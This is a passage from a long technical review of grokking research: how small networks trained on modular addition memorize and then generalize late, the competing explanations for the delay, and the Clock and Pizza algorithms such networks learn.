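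Four more runs with different starting weights went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup took different amounts of time in each. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose and the network never grokked, which shows that long training alone does not make excluded loss rise.

The last two phases partly overlap. Nanda and colleagues say the circuit forms well before grokking, but restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving while the network loses its memorized answers.

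### Why test accuracy waits for cleanup

In the middle of training, the logits are roughly the sum of a memorized part and a part made of waves. Both parts favor the right answer on training pairs, but only the waves do on test pairs. There the memorized part is effectively noise, because the network never trained on those pairs. The network fails a test pair when this noise is large enough to give a wrong answer the highest logit, even though a working calculation is already contributing to the logits.

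Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy with only the five key frequencies left in the logits. During training, this edited network was more accurate than the intact one. The network could therefore already generalize when the other frequencies were removed from its output.

During cleanup, weight decay pushes the network towards small weights. Once the waves alone give a low training loss, the memorized part contributes little, and weight decay removes it. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this process speeds up because each improvement in the circuit makes the memorized part less useful. That would help to explain why a gradual change in the network leads to a sudden change in test results.

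In the mainline run, the key frequencies grew in importance over 8,000 epochs before test accuracy jumped. If the network had found the general solution by chance, they should have mattered little until shortly before the jump. The gradual growth is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that training wanders at random until it lands on a solution. Nanda and colleagues attribute a version of that idea to Beren Millidge, who suggested in 2022 that a network that has fitted its training data drifts among the many weight settings that fit equally well. Training seems to move towards the general solution instead, though chance still plays a part through the starting weights.

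### What the measures need to know, and what they can't predict

Restricted and excluded loss depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues identified from the finished network. At epoch 1,400, nobody could have known which five frequencies this run would end up using. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. Nanda and colleagues report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. This version doesn't require the final network, but researchers still need to know that the network will use waves at all.

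That knowledge is specific to the task, and the paper lists task-independent measures as a goal for later work. Several now exist, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes three: the density of the regions where a network behaves linearly, the sparsity of the weights that contribute to its output, and a statistic that measures dependencies among groups of neurons. Researchers can use all three to detect grokking without knowing the algorithm the network learns, but the 2026 paper argues that none of them explains why generalization comes late. The measure based on linear regions also needs separate tuning for each architecture.

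Even when the rule is known, the original measures can give very little warning. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted them to a task in which the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. The plateau lasted thousands of epochs, but restricted loss started to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. Weight movement, which Barak and colleagues had used, levelled off early in training.

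Lin and Wang found earlier signs of change by briefly raising or lowering weight decay during training, then restoring it and recording how much sooner or later the network generalized. Early in the plateau, the size and direction of the change had no consistent effect. Later in the plateau, raising weight decay reliably made the network generalize sooner, and lowering it delayed generalization. In one example run, this pattern appeared around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, more than 4,000 epochs before the network reached 95% test accuracy. They saw the same pattern in 16 runs on modular addition.

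So the network can change well before the jump, even when restricted loss barely reflects it. The method can't be used to forecast the jump, though, because the example run needed 3,310 retrained copies of the network, and the researchers couldn't measure anything until those copies had generalized.

The main gap in the original work is forecasting. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general threshold for predicting when test accuracy will jump. A falling restricted loss shows that a change is under way, but not when the jump will come. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on early detection, reports that weight size is not much help either, because it usually shifts at or after the transition. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the similarity between embeddings forecasts the rise in test accuracy for modular addition, but this doesn't establish whether the same signal would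 work on a task whose solution nobody knows.

### Waves at the end of memorization

In the mainline run, restricted loss stays high until memorization is over. A later paper, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026), suggests that parts of the solution may already be present by then. Swaroop trained networks with a single layer of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using the mainline model's optimizer settings. Some networks saw only correct labels, while others had between 5% and 30% of their training labels replaced with wrong ones. Each setting had 15 runs.

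Every neuron in such a network has a list of input weights for a, another for b, and a list of output weights for the possible answers. In most neurons, all three lists were periodic with the same frequency. The input weights were closer to square waves, which switch between a high and a low value, than to the smooth waves in the mainline model. The output wave's phase, meaning how far it is shifted along, was the sum of the two input phases, as addition requires. Multiplying cos(wa − φ₁) by cos(wb − φ₂) produces a wave in a + b with the phase φ₁ + φ₂, and an output wave with the same phase peaks at the matching answer.

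Swaroop then rebuilt each network, keeping only one frequency and three phases per neuron. He replaced the input weights with perfect square waves and the output weights with perfect cosines. The table compares the real and rebuilt networks on held-out pairs. "End of memorization" is when a network first got 99% of its training examples right.

| Training labels | Checkpoint | Real network | Rebuilt network |
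|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | End of memorization | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| All correct | End of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong | End of memorization | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong | End of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

The jump from 0.40% to 95.8% highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from networks that had finished training on data with 30% wrong labels and never generalized, so it does not describe a network on the way to grokking. The relevant number here is the still striking 85.2% for clean networks at the end of memorization.

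The rebuilding step itself raises accuracy considerably. It gives the network ideal waves, sets all their heights to 1 and removes the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input). When Swaroop kept the learned heights and biases, accuracy at the end of memorization was much lower, between 37% and 63% depending on the share of wrong labels. But rebuilding from random weights gave only chance accuracy, about 1%, so ideal waves aren't enough on their own, and the frequencies and phases must come from training.

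This probably also explains why restricted loss did not reveal the structure that early. Restricted loss leaves each wave at its actual height, so faint waves have little effect on it, while the rebuilding procedure scales every wave to full strength. The two networks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The method fails on networks with tanh neurons, which use a smooth S-shaped curve in place of ReLU. These networks generalized with 99.6% accuracy, but their rebuilt versions scored about 1% even at the end of training. The phases in the original networks follow the sum rule only up to a shift of half a cycle, which the method does not handle. A low score after rebuilding therefore doesn't prove that a network lacks a general solution.

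### Features that change while the loss is flat

In the mainline run, training loss is already close to zero during circuit formation, so it has little room to fall. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked whether a network can also keep learning while its training loss is stuck clearly above zero.

Their main experiment used 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 80% of the table modulo 31. Before starting the runs, they chose to judge the period from update 4,500 to update 12,000. They tracked two quantities. The Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the neurons' outputs that depends only on the sum a + b. The refit is a new readout, fitted to the neurons' outputs on the training pairs and tested on held-out pairs. It never becomes part of the network, so it shows what someone could extract from the neurons at that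 moment.

During the chosen period, all 20 networks classified every training pair correctly, and their training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. A loss of 1.5 means giving the right answer a probability of about 22%, which is enough to classify a pair correctly if every other answer gets less. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. The refit reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves took until updates 9,631 to 11,665, so the neurons could support correct answers at least 3,000 updates before the network's own readout gave them.

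The result depends heavily on how the networks were trained. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual optimizer whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. They chose the settings and the period after a search that used held-out accuracy from separate runs. Results at other moduli were much weaker. In a related test with a stricter criterion, 9 of 10 one-layer networks passed at modulus 23, 4 of 10 at 31, and none at 47, 61 or 101. They also prove that a network can learn while its loss is flat, but only for specially constructed starting weights. One of the theorems applies only to networks with more than 500,000 neurons at modulus 101.

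They repeated the experiment on arithmetic modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer whose layout was similar to the mainline model's. In all 10 runs, training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%, which met their criterion. To get this result, they had to scale the logits by a factor that slowly shrank during training. Without that factor, training loss fell by 7% to 10% as the network generalized.

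In the transformer, the ordinary refit lagged behind the network. When the researchers restricted the refit to the eight strongest frequencies, selected using only the training data, it led the network in all 10 runs. Keeping only those frequencies in the network's own logits gave about the same lead, roughly 700 updates at 50% accuracy. This test is similar to Nanda and colleagues' test with the five key frequencies, except that the researchers did not need the finished network to choose the frequencies. The result again suggests that memorized terms were masking a calculation that already worked.

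## Why does the network memorize first and generalize later?

An explanation of grokking has to cover why training finds a memorized solution first and why the network doesn't stay there once its training loss is almost zero. Researchers broadly agree that the general solution takes longer to learn, but they disagree about why and about what later moves the network towards it.

### Slow representations and large weights

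*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu and colleagues, attributes the delay to the embedding. They analysed a toy network for ordinary, non-modular addition. It adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes only the total to a decoder, a small MLP that produces the answer. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 give the decoder the same input, so a decoder that has learned one sum also gets the other right. If the embeddings are scattered at random, the decoder has to learn every pair separately. The network therefore generalizes only once the embeddings are evenly spaced, and the training set must contain enough sums to determine that arrangement.

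*Towards Understanding Grokking* reports four outcomes across different training settings: comprehension, where the network generalizes quickly; grokking; memorization; and confusion, where the network doesn't even fit its training data. Orderly embeddings formed only in comprehension and grokking.

This theory explains why there is a critical amount of data, but the toy network has addition built into it. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) also object in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the theory can't explain networks that generalize only partly.

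In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues looked instead at the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They trained networks with the norm fixed at different values and plotted the resulting losses against it. The training loss curve was L-shaped, high for small norms and then flat and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss curve was U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate norm that they call the Goldilocks zone.

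A network that starts with a norm above this zone quickly finds a solution that fits the training data. The training loss is then flat, so almost nothing except regularization moves the weights. If weight decay of strength γ is the only force left, the norm shrinks from its starting value w₀ as w₀e^(−γt), and it reaches the zone's norm w_c after a time of

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the wait before the network generalizes. The researchers checked this by training a small network to imitate another network. The time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on weight decay, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it.

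They then produced grokking on ordinary data by using unusually large starting weights and small training sets. A network trained on 1,000 movie reviews, with starting weights six times the normal size, fitted its training data within about 100 steps and began to generalize around step 1,000. On data about molecules, a network with starting weights three times the normal size grokked without weight decay, so something else must have caused the delayed generalization in that run.

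Networks grok modular arithmetic from normal starting weights, and one proposed explanation involves the embedding. While the embeddings are random, the decoder has to tell apart a number of cases proportional to p², where p is the modulus. Once they become orderly, that number is proportional to p. Telling apart more cases requires larger weights, so a starting norm that suits random embeddings is too large for orderly ones. Holding the weight norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay between memorization and generalization on arithmetic.

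The image example is the least convincing. *Two Speeds of Learning* re-examines the run on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The run used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and starting weights more than four times the normal size. Its final test accuracy was about 80%, while a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, can reach nearly 98%. Before the late improvement, the network's internal representation of the digits was getting worse. With normal starting weights and the full training set, the delay disappeared. The run shows that large starting weights can delay generalization, but this delay may have little in common with the one in arithmetic.

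### A circuit that costs less but takes longer to learn

Varma and colleagues treat the memorizing and generalizing solutions as two circuits in the same network and compare their efficiency, defined as the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given weight norm. Larger logits lower the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is correct, but weight decay penalizes the weights needed to produce them. The network can therefore lower its total loss by moving weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

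On this account, grokking needs three ingredients: a generalizing circuit alongside a memorizing one, greater efficiency in the generalizing circuit, and slower learning of it. To check that these are enough, the researchers built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. Both gave correct answers on the training set, but only one did so on the test set. The logits were

w_G × (general table) + w_M × (memorized table),

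and training adjusted only the two strengths. Each strength was the product of two numbers. Since the gradient for each number is proportional to the other, a small starting value made the general table slow to grow.

With all three ingredients, the general table didn't grow significantly until around step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorized one. When the general table was less efficient than the memorized one, test loss stayed high. When both tables were learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but because they were built in, it can't show that real networks have them.

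The better evidence comes from a prediction about dataset size. A memorizing circuit has to store every new training example, so it should need larger weights as the training set grows. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so its weights shouldn't need to grow. At some critical dataset size, the two circuits should be equally efficient, and below that size weight decay should favor memorization.

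Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They isolated memorization by training networks on random answers, which no rule can predict. They isolated generalization by using large training sets and keeping only networks in which the trigonometric waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As the dataset grew, memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits, but generalizing networks did not. Results varied a lot between random starting points, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the generalizing ones for the same logits.

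The theory also led the researchers to predict **ungrokking**, in which a network that has already generalized goes back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on the whole table until the networks answered everything correctly, then continued training on only part of it. Test accuracy stayed high when the remaining part was large and fell to nearly zero when it was small, with a sharp transition in between. As the researchers had predicted, changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved the transition, because weight decay affects both circuits alike. The result held on other tasks too.

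Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the researchers only removed examples. The network already answered the remaining examples correctly, so there was no new task to displace the old one.

They also looked for **semi-grokking**, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows for this outcome but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples (about 12% to 16% of the table). At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one example settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. The researchers suspect that many of the six would also have generalized fully with more training, so semi-grokking supports the theory much less strongly than ungrokking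 does.

Varma and colleagues' account relies on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. They acknowledge this as the account's biggest limitation and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect. They also don't explain why the generalizing circuit develops slowly, so their account only partly explains the delay.

### Features that hardly change at first

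Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a reason for the slow start. They use a known distinction between two ways in which a network can learn. In lazy training, the weights w stay so close to their random starting values w₀ that the network behaves approximately as

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for input x changes with each weight. These sensitivities act as the network's features, and in lazy training they stay as they were at the start. The network can only find a better way to combine them. In rich training, the features themselves change.

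Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training set using its random initial features and only later learns features that suit the task. This requires that the initial features suit the task poorly and that the training set be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but too small for it to do so immediately.

In a task with D inputs, where the target is the square of one weighted sum of the inputs, a lazy network, which doesn't learn features, needs a number of examples proportional to D² to generalize. A network that learns features needs a number proportional to D. For D = 100, ignoring constant factors, the lazy network needs about 10,000 examples and the feature-learning network about 100. With 1,000 examples, a network can first fit the training data lazily and fail on the test set, then improve later as its weights align with the weighted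 sum that determines the target.

To test the idea, they multiplied the network's output by a factor α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features don't need to change much. Raising α lengthened the delay, and lowering it removed the delay. Adjusting α also made grokking gradually vanish in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used.

These experiments also challenge the idea that shrinking weights cause grokking. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. They argue that large starting weights produced grokking in *Omnigrok* by making training lazy. Rescaling the outputs or labels had the same effect without changing the starting weights.

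Other theoretical work supports the two-stage picture. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports that Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues proved the same year that, under idealized conditions and with small weight decay, a sharp switch from lazy to rich training produces grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase that leads to the rich one, and notes that the switch tends to come later and less sharply without weight decay. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a case of poor initialization and recommends starting in the rich regime, for example with smaller weights, instead of waiting for the network to get there.

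Read strictly, the lazy-to-rich account implies that the network's representation should barely improve until test accuracy starts to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* tests this by separating the final layer, or readout, from everything before it. Its main measure is the critical dimension, which is the smallest number of random dimensions onto which the internal representations can be projected with flat boundaries still separating the groups of inputs with different answers at least half the time. A lower number means the answers are easier to tell apart.

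The critical dimension fell throughout training in networks for modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. Part of this fall came before test accuracy began to rise: 20% to 80% of it on training data, and 5% to 50% on test data. Meanwhile, the direction in which training pushed the readout suited the training examples much better than the test examples. That gap closed as the network generalized, and was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

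So the representation improves gradually while the readout fits the training set too quickly. The gradual improvement rules out a completely lazy first stage, but Kumar and colleagues' account is still consistent with it if "lazy" means slow. Their account doesn't explain why the representation learns more slowly than the readout.

### When rounding stops the learning

Prieto and colleagues blame failures to grok without weight decay on rounding errors in the softmax, which arise when the computer adds up the exponentials of the logits. The usual number format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, so once the right answer's logit exceeds another by about 17, adding the smaller exponential doesn't change the total. When this happens with every wrong answer, the computed probability of the right answer is exactly 1 and the loss is exactly 0. The gradient that would strengthen the right answer also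 becomes exactly 0, so the example stops contributing much to learning. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports experiments on MLPs trained on addition modulo 113 without regularization. At each epoch, the researchers counted the examples affected by softmax collapse, in which rounding error makes the right answer's gradient exactly zero. With an intermediate amount of data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when the collapse set in. With less data, the collapse came before test accuracy rose, so the network looked as if it could never grok. Calculating the softmax in float64, a more precise number format, delayed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further. As a check, the researchers deliberately set the right answer's gradient to zero, and generalization stopped in much the same way.

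Higher precision only delays the problem, so they also replaced the exponential in the softmax. Their replacement, StableMax, maps a logit x to x + 1 if x is zero or more and to 1/(1 − x) if x is negative. These values grow and shrink far more slowly than e^x. With StableMax and no weight decay, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked, whereas with the ordinary softmax they had stayed at chance. The networks' weight norm increased substantially as they grokked.

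The collapse explains why grokking fails to happen. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to what drives the logits up. Once every training answer is correct, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to scale up all the logits by the same factor. With two possible answers, doubling the correct answer's logit lead from 5 to 10 cuts the wrong answer's probability from 0.7% to 0.005% without changing any prediction. They found that training steps after memorization point largely in this direction. When they removed that part of each step, with a method called ⊥Grad, the networks generalized quickly, without the initial period of overfitting.

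The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded, so it is not a property of modular addition itself. Replacing the usual list of 113 entries per number with a random string of 14 bits made memorization harder, and training and test accuracy rose together.

This best explains why weight decay, which keeps the logits from growing out of control, so often seems essential with cross-entropy loss. It can't fully explain grokking, because Kumar and colleagues' arithmetic network grokked with squared error, which involves no softmax.

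### Grokking without a neural network

Miller and colleagues looked for grokking in models that aren't neural networks to test how general an explanation needs to be. Their simplest case was linear regression, which predicts a value from a weighted sum of inputs. They gave it one useful input, x, and three distractions, x², x³ and sin(100x), with only two training examples. The starting weight was 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each distraction. Validation accuracy stayed well below training accuracy from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000 and caught up by around epoch 2,000, but it didn't catch up when they trained without weight decay.

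Gaussian processes can show similar delays. They predict the value at a new point from the training points, giving nearby ones more influence. Training adjusts only a few settings, such as how quickly that influence fades with distance. When a Gaussian process learned a sine wave from three different initial settings, it grokked only from the one with low error and high complexity. Its path to the better solution didn't resemble the spherical Goldilocks zone.

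Miller and colleagues conclude that grokking can occur whenever a complex solution that fits the data is easy to reach, a simpler one is hard to reach, and a penalty on complexity slowly moves the model to the simpler one. They also used this idea to lengthen the delay before generalization in neural networks by adding 10 to 40 random bits to each input. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

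The linear model is a problem for any theory meant to cover every case of grokking, because it has no hidden features to learn or circuits to choose between and is always "lazy" in Kumar and colleagues' sense. But the researchers had to choose its starting weights very carefully to get the effect, and validation accuracy didn't always reach 100%. The result shows that a delay between training and test accuracy can have several causes, so a transformer learning modular addition may be delayed for a different reason than this four-weight model.

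### Frequencies that compete inside a neuron

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow individual waves in the weights from the start of training. They used networks with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention, mostly on addition modulo 23. A neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, but by the end of training a single frequency dominates.

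Each frequency in a neuron has an input wave with phase φ and an output wave with phase ψ. Both numbers being added pass through the same input weights, so the two waves work together when ψ = 2φ, a special case of the sum rule that Swaroop found. The cosine of 2φ − ψ controls how fast the waves grow, and the sine of 2φ − ψ controls how fast their phases move towards alignment. Growth also speeds up as the waves get larger, so a frequency that starts slightly stronger and better aligned outgrows the others. He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

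They also explain how such neurons can add up to a correct answer, which the 2023 analysis had only measured. Each neuron produces the useful wave along with unwanted ones. If the neurons cover all the frequencies equally and their phases are evenly spread, most of the unwanted waves cancel, leaving a peak at the right answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The proof is for an idealized network whose neurons square their input. The mainline model, with its five frequencies, doesn't meet the conditions.

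To study grokking, they trained on 75% of the table with a weight decay of 2 and found three stages:

1. **Memorization.** The weights grow quickly, and all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different speeds. The network first learns pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Its accuracy on the other training pairs drops to zero before it learns those too.
2. **First generalization stage.** The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. Test loss drops sharply, even though the total weight norm is still rising.
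3. **Second generalization stage.** From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

Memorization here is an untidy version of the final solution, with too many frequencies in each neuron. That fits Swaroop's finding that periodic structure is already present when memorization ends. But the network adds the representations of its two inputs, so it gives the same output for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3. Once it has memorized the training set, it also gets the reversed pairs right. These make up roughly seven in ten test pairs in this setup, so only the remaining pairs show a delay. The theory mostly covers training on the complete table, where there is no test set, so the evidence for the three stages comes from the experiment.

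### Small differences that decide the outcome

Most of these explanations describe a typical run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how much runs differ in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters. He counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out examples and compared success rates over many random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices.

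The success rate on addition modulo 10 was 20% without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1, and 0% with 1.0, which matches the pattern in *Omnigrok*. Success also depended on the amount of training data. On (a·b + c·d) mod 10, no run succeeded when the training set contained about 8% of the possible inputs, and every run succeeded at 40%. Ootani connects this threshold to Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size.

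He then changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the tiny rounding errors. Going from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, but the number of successes only went from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes, with 86 successes on one and 85 on the other. These errors only changed which runs succeeded and, unlike Softmax Collapse, didn't systematically prevent generalization.

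Some of his early results disappeared when he repeated them. The choice of seeds caused a drop in the success rate from 95% to 45% that at first seemed to come from the GPU. Claims about grokking based on one or two runs deserve suspicion for the same reason.

The study has limits as an explanation of the delay. The network had already trained on English text, the moduli went no higher than 10, and training accuracy was only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy. Ootani mostly measured whether networks generalize at all, so his results are less useful for explaining why they generalize late.

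### Which explanations can be true together

Several of these accounts describe different parts of the same process. Lazy training and the rapid growth of the logits can both explain why the general solution is slow to appear. Circuit efficiency can explain why training favors that solution once it exists, and the work on embeddings and frequencies describes what the network has to learn. Softmax Collapse explains why the process sometimes stops before it finishes.

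The explanations conflict over the role of the weight norm. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the norm and grokking are widely correlated but that the causal link is unclear. Kumar and colleagues, using squared error, and Prieto and colleagues, using StableMax, tested this link by training without weight decay and tracking the norm. In both cases, the norm rose while the network generalized. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, so the simplest version of the *Omnigrok* explanation can't be right for every network, even though weight decay usually helps.

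Ungrokking is the best test of whether the lazy-to-rich account is enough by itself. A network that has generalized has learned good features, and the account gives no reason to expect it to lose them when training continues on fewer examples. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, so they have the best-supported explanation of which solution the network ends up with, at least when it trains with weight decay.

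It is harder to say whether that preference exists without weight decay. Repeating the ungrokking experiment without it would be one way to find out, using StableMax so that rounding errors don't stop the learning. If the network still went back to memorizing, gradient descent alone would favor the more efficient circuit, as Varma and colleagues suspect. If it kept its general solution however long it trained, their explanation would apply only to networks trained with weight decay or something similar.

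## Do other networks add in the same way?

The Clock algorithm relies partly on attention that changes with the input, but networks with fixed attention or no attention also learn modular addition. Nearly all the networks that researchers have analyzed use waves both to represent numbers and to score answers. They differ in how they combine the waves for a with the waves for b, and researchers disagree about whether those differences amount to separate algorithms.

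### Weights from a formula

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives weights that let a network add modulo p without training. The network has one hidden layer and no attention, and its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. It receives each number as a list of p entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0.

Each neuron has a frequency k and three phases. With w = 2πk/p, it reads a through the weight cos(wa + φ₁), reads b through cos(wb + φ₂), and adds to the logit for c through cos(wc + φ₃). Squaring the sum of the first two gives

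(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))² = 1 + ½cos(2wa + 2φ₁) + ½cos(2wb + 2φ₂) + cos(w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂) + cos(w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂).

Only the last term is useful. Multiplied by the output weight, it contributes

½cos(w(a+b−c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

to the logit for c, along with a second wave that the network doesn't need. Gromov sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, which removes the phase, so the contributions of all the neurons peak together at the right answer. The other terms keep random phases. In a wide network, where every frequency appears many times with different phases, they largely cancel.

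The separate phases for a and b matter here. In the networks that He, Wang and colleagues analysed, φ₁ equals φ₂, so the terms in 2a and 2b also lose their phases, which explains the leftover peaks there.

The formula becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, and it also works with enough ReLU neurons. It extends to any task of the form f(a) + g(b), such as a² + b², because the input weights can use f(a) in place of a. For (a + b)², the formula is right only about half the time, because the readout has to undo the squaring and most squares have two roots.

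Gromov then trained the same kind of network with plain gradient descent, squared error and no regularization, and it grokked. In the trained neurons, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered sharply around zero, as the formula requires. At a given width, the trained networks were more accurate than the formula, because training produced phases that cancel better than random ones. *Modular addition without black-boxes* objects that Gromov showed only that each neuron has a single frequency, which would not prove that the network follows the formula. But Gromov also measured the phases, which tests the condition that makes the formula work.

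Wave-shaped weights also appear without ordinary gradient descent. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports them in a similar squaring network trained with a different algorithm.

### Why training might favor waves

Gromov's formula shows that waves work, but not why training should find them. Morwani and colleagues offered a reason in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization* (2023), based on the margin, the gap between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong one. According to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they proved that Gromov's solution, with every frequency present, has the largest margin possible. (The comparison only makes sense for weights of limited size, since any network can widen its margin by scaling up its weights.)

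Using every frequency gives a larger margin per wave. With the mainline model's modulus, five equal waves at the key frequencies put the right answer ahead by about 0.48 per wave, compared with about 1.01 for all 56. Training with weight decay should therefore favor using many frequencies.

The mainline model nevertheless uses only five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn nearly all the possible frequencies, about half as many as there are numbers. Adding either a trainable embedding or another hidden layer cuts this to a handful. The researchers say they don't know why, so the margin argument covers Gromov's network much better than it covers a transformer.

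### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers with constant attention, which gives the two numbers the same weight whatever they are. Such attention can add the embeddings of a and b but cannot multiply them. The networks still learned addition modulo 59, and in the ones that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely the embeddings still formed circles. For a frequency with w = 2πk/p, the networks did the following:

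1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb.
2. Attention averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at
 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. The neurons double the angle of the midpoint, which gives approximately
 |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).
4. The readout compares this point with each candidate c, which gives c the logit
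 |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

A clock face shows why the angle has to double. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. But both pairs add to 4, because 16 is four o'clock. All the pairs with a given answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite wedges, and the network has to give the same answer for both.

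Absolute values do this, and ReLU neurons can easily produce them, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Zhong and colleagues give an example based on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t.

With t = w(a+b)/2, the right-hand side is the cosine of the total angle, and the network has reached it without multiplying anything.

Averaging fails when the two points are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The network therefore gets the same midpoint for both pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, because 59 is odd, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| falls to 0.027 and the right answer's lead almost disappears.

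A second frequency helps because it arranges the numbers differently around the circle. The main network in the study used the frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers 26 apart are almost opposite each other at frequency 17, where the factor is only 0.027. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can still identify the answer.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues edited the embeddings so that only one circle remained. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles it was 91.4%. (A footnote gives 99.7% for the three main circles, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.)

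The network had a further remedy. Each main circle came with what the researchers call an accompanying circle, where the numbers have twice the frequency. Points that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on the accompanying one. Its contribution to the logit is

−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)),

where w is still the main circle's value. For nearly opposite pairs, cos(w(a−b)) is close to −1, so the whole expression supports the right answer just where the main circle is weakest. These extra circles mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, while removing all of them from the finished network lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%.

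### Telling Pizza from Clock

The two algorithms predict different logits and different gradients, and Zhong and colleagues built a test on each.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. In the Pizza algorithm only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so the responses are the same and the score is close to 100%. In the Clock algorithm the network multiplies a's waves by b's, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

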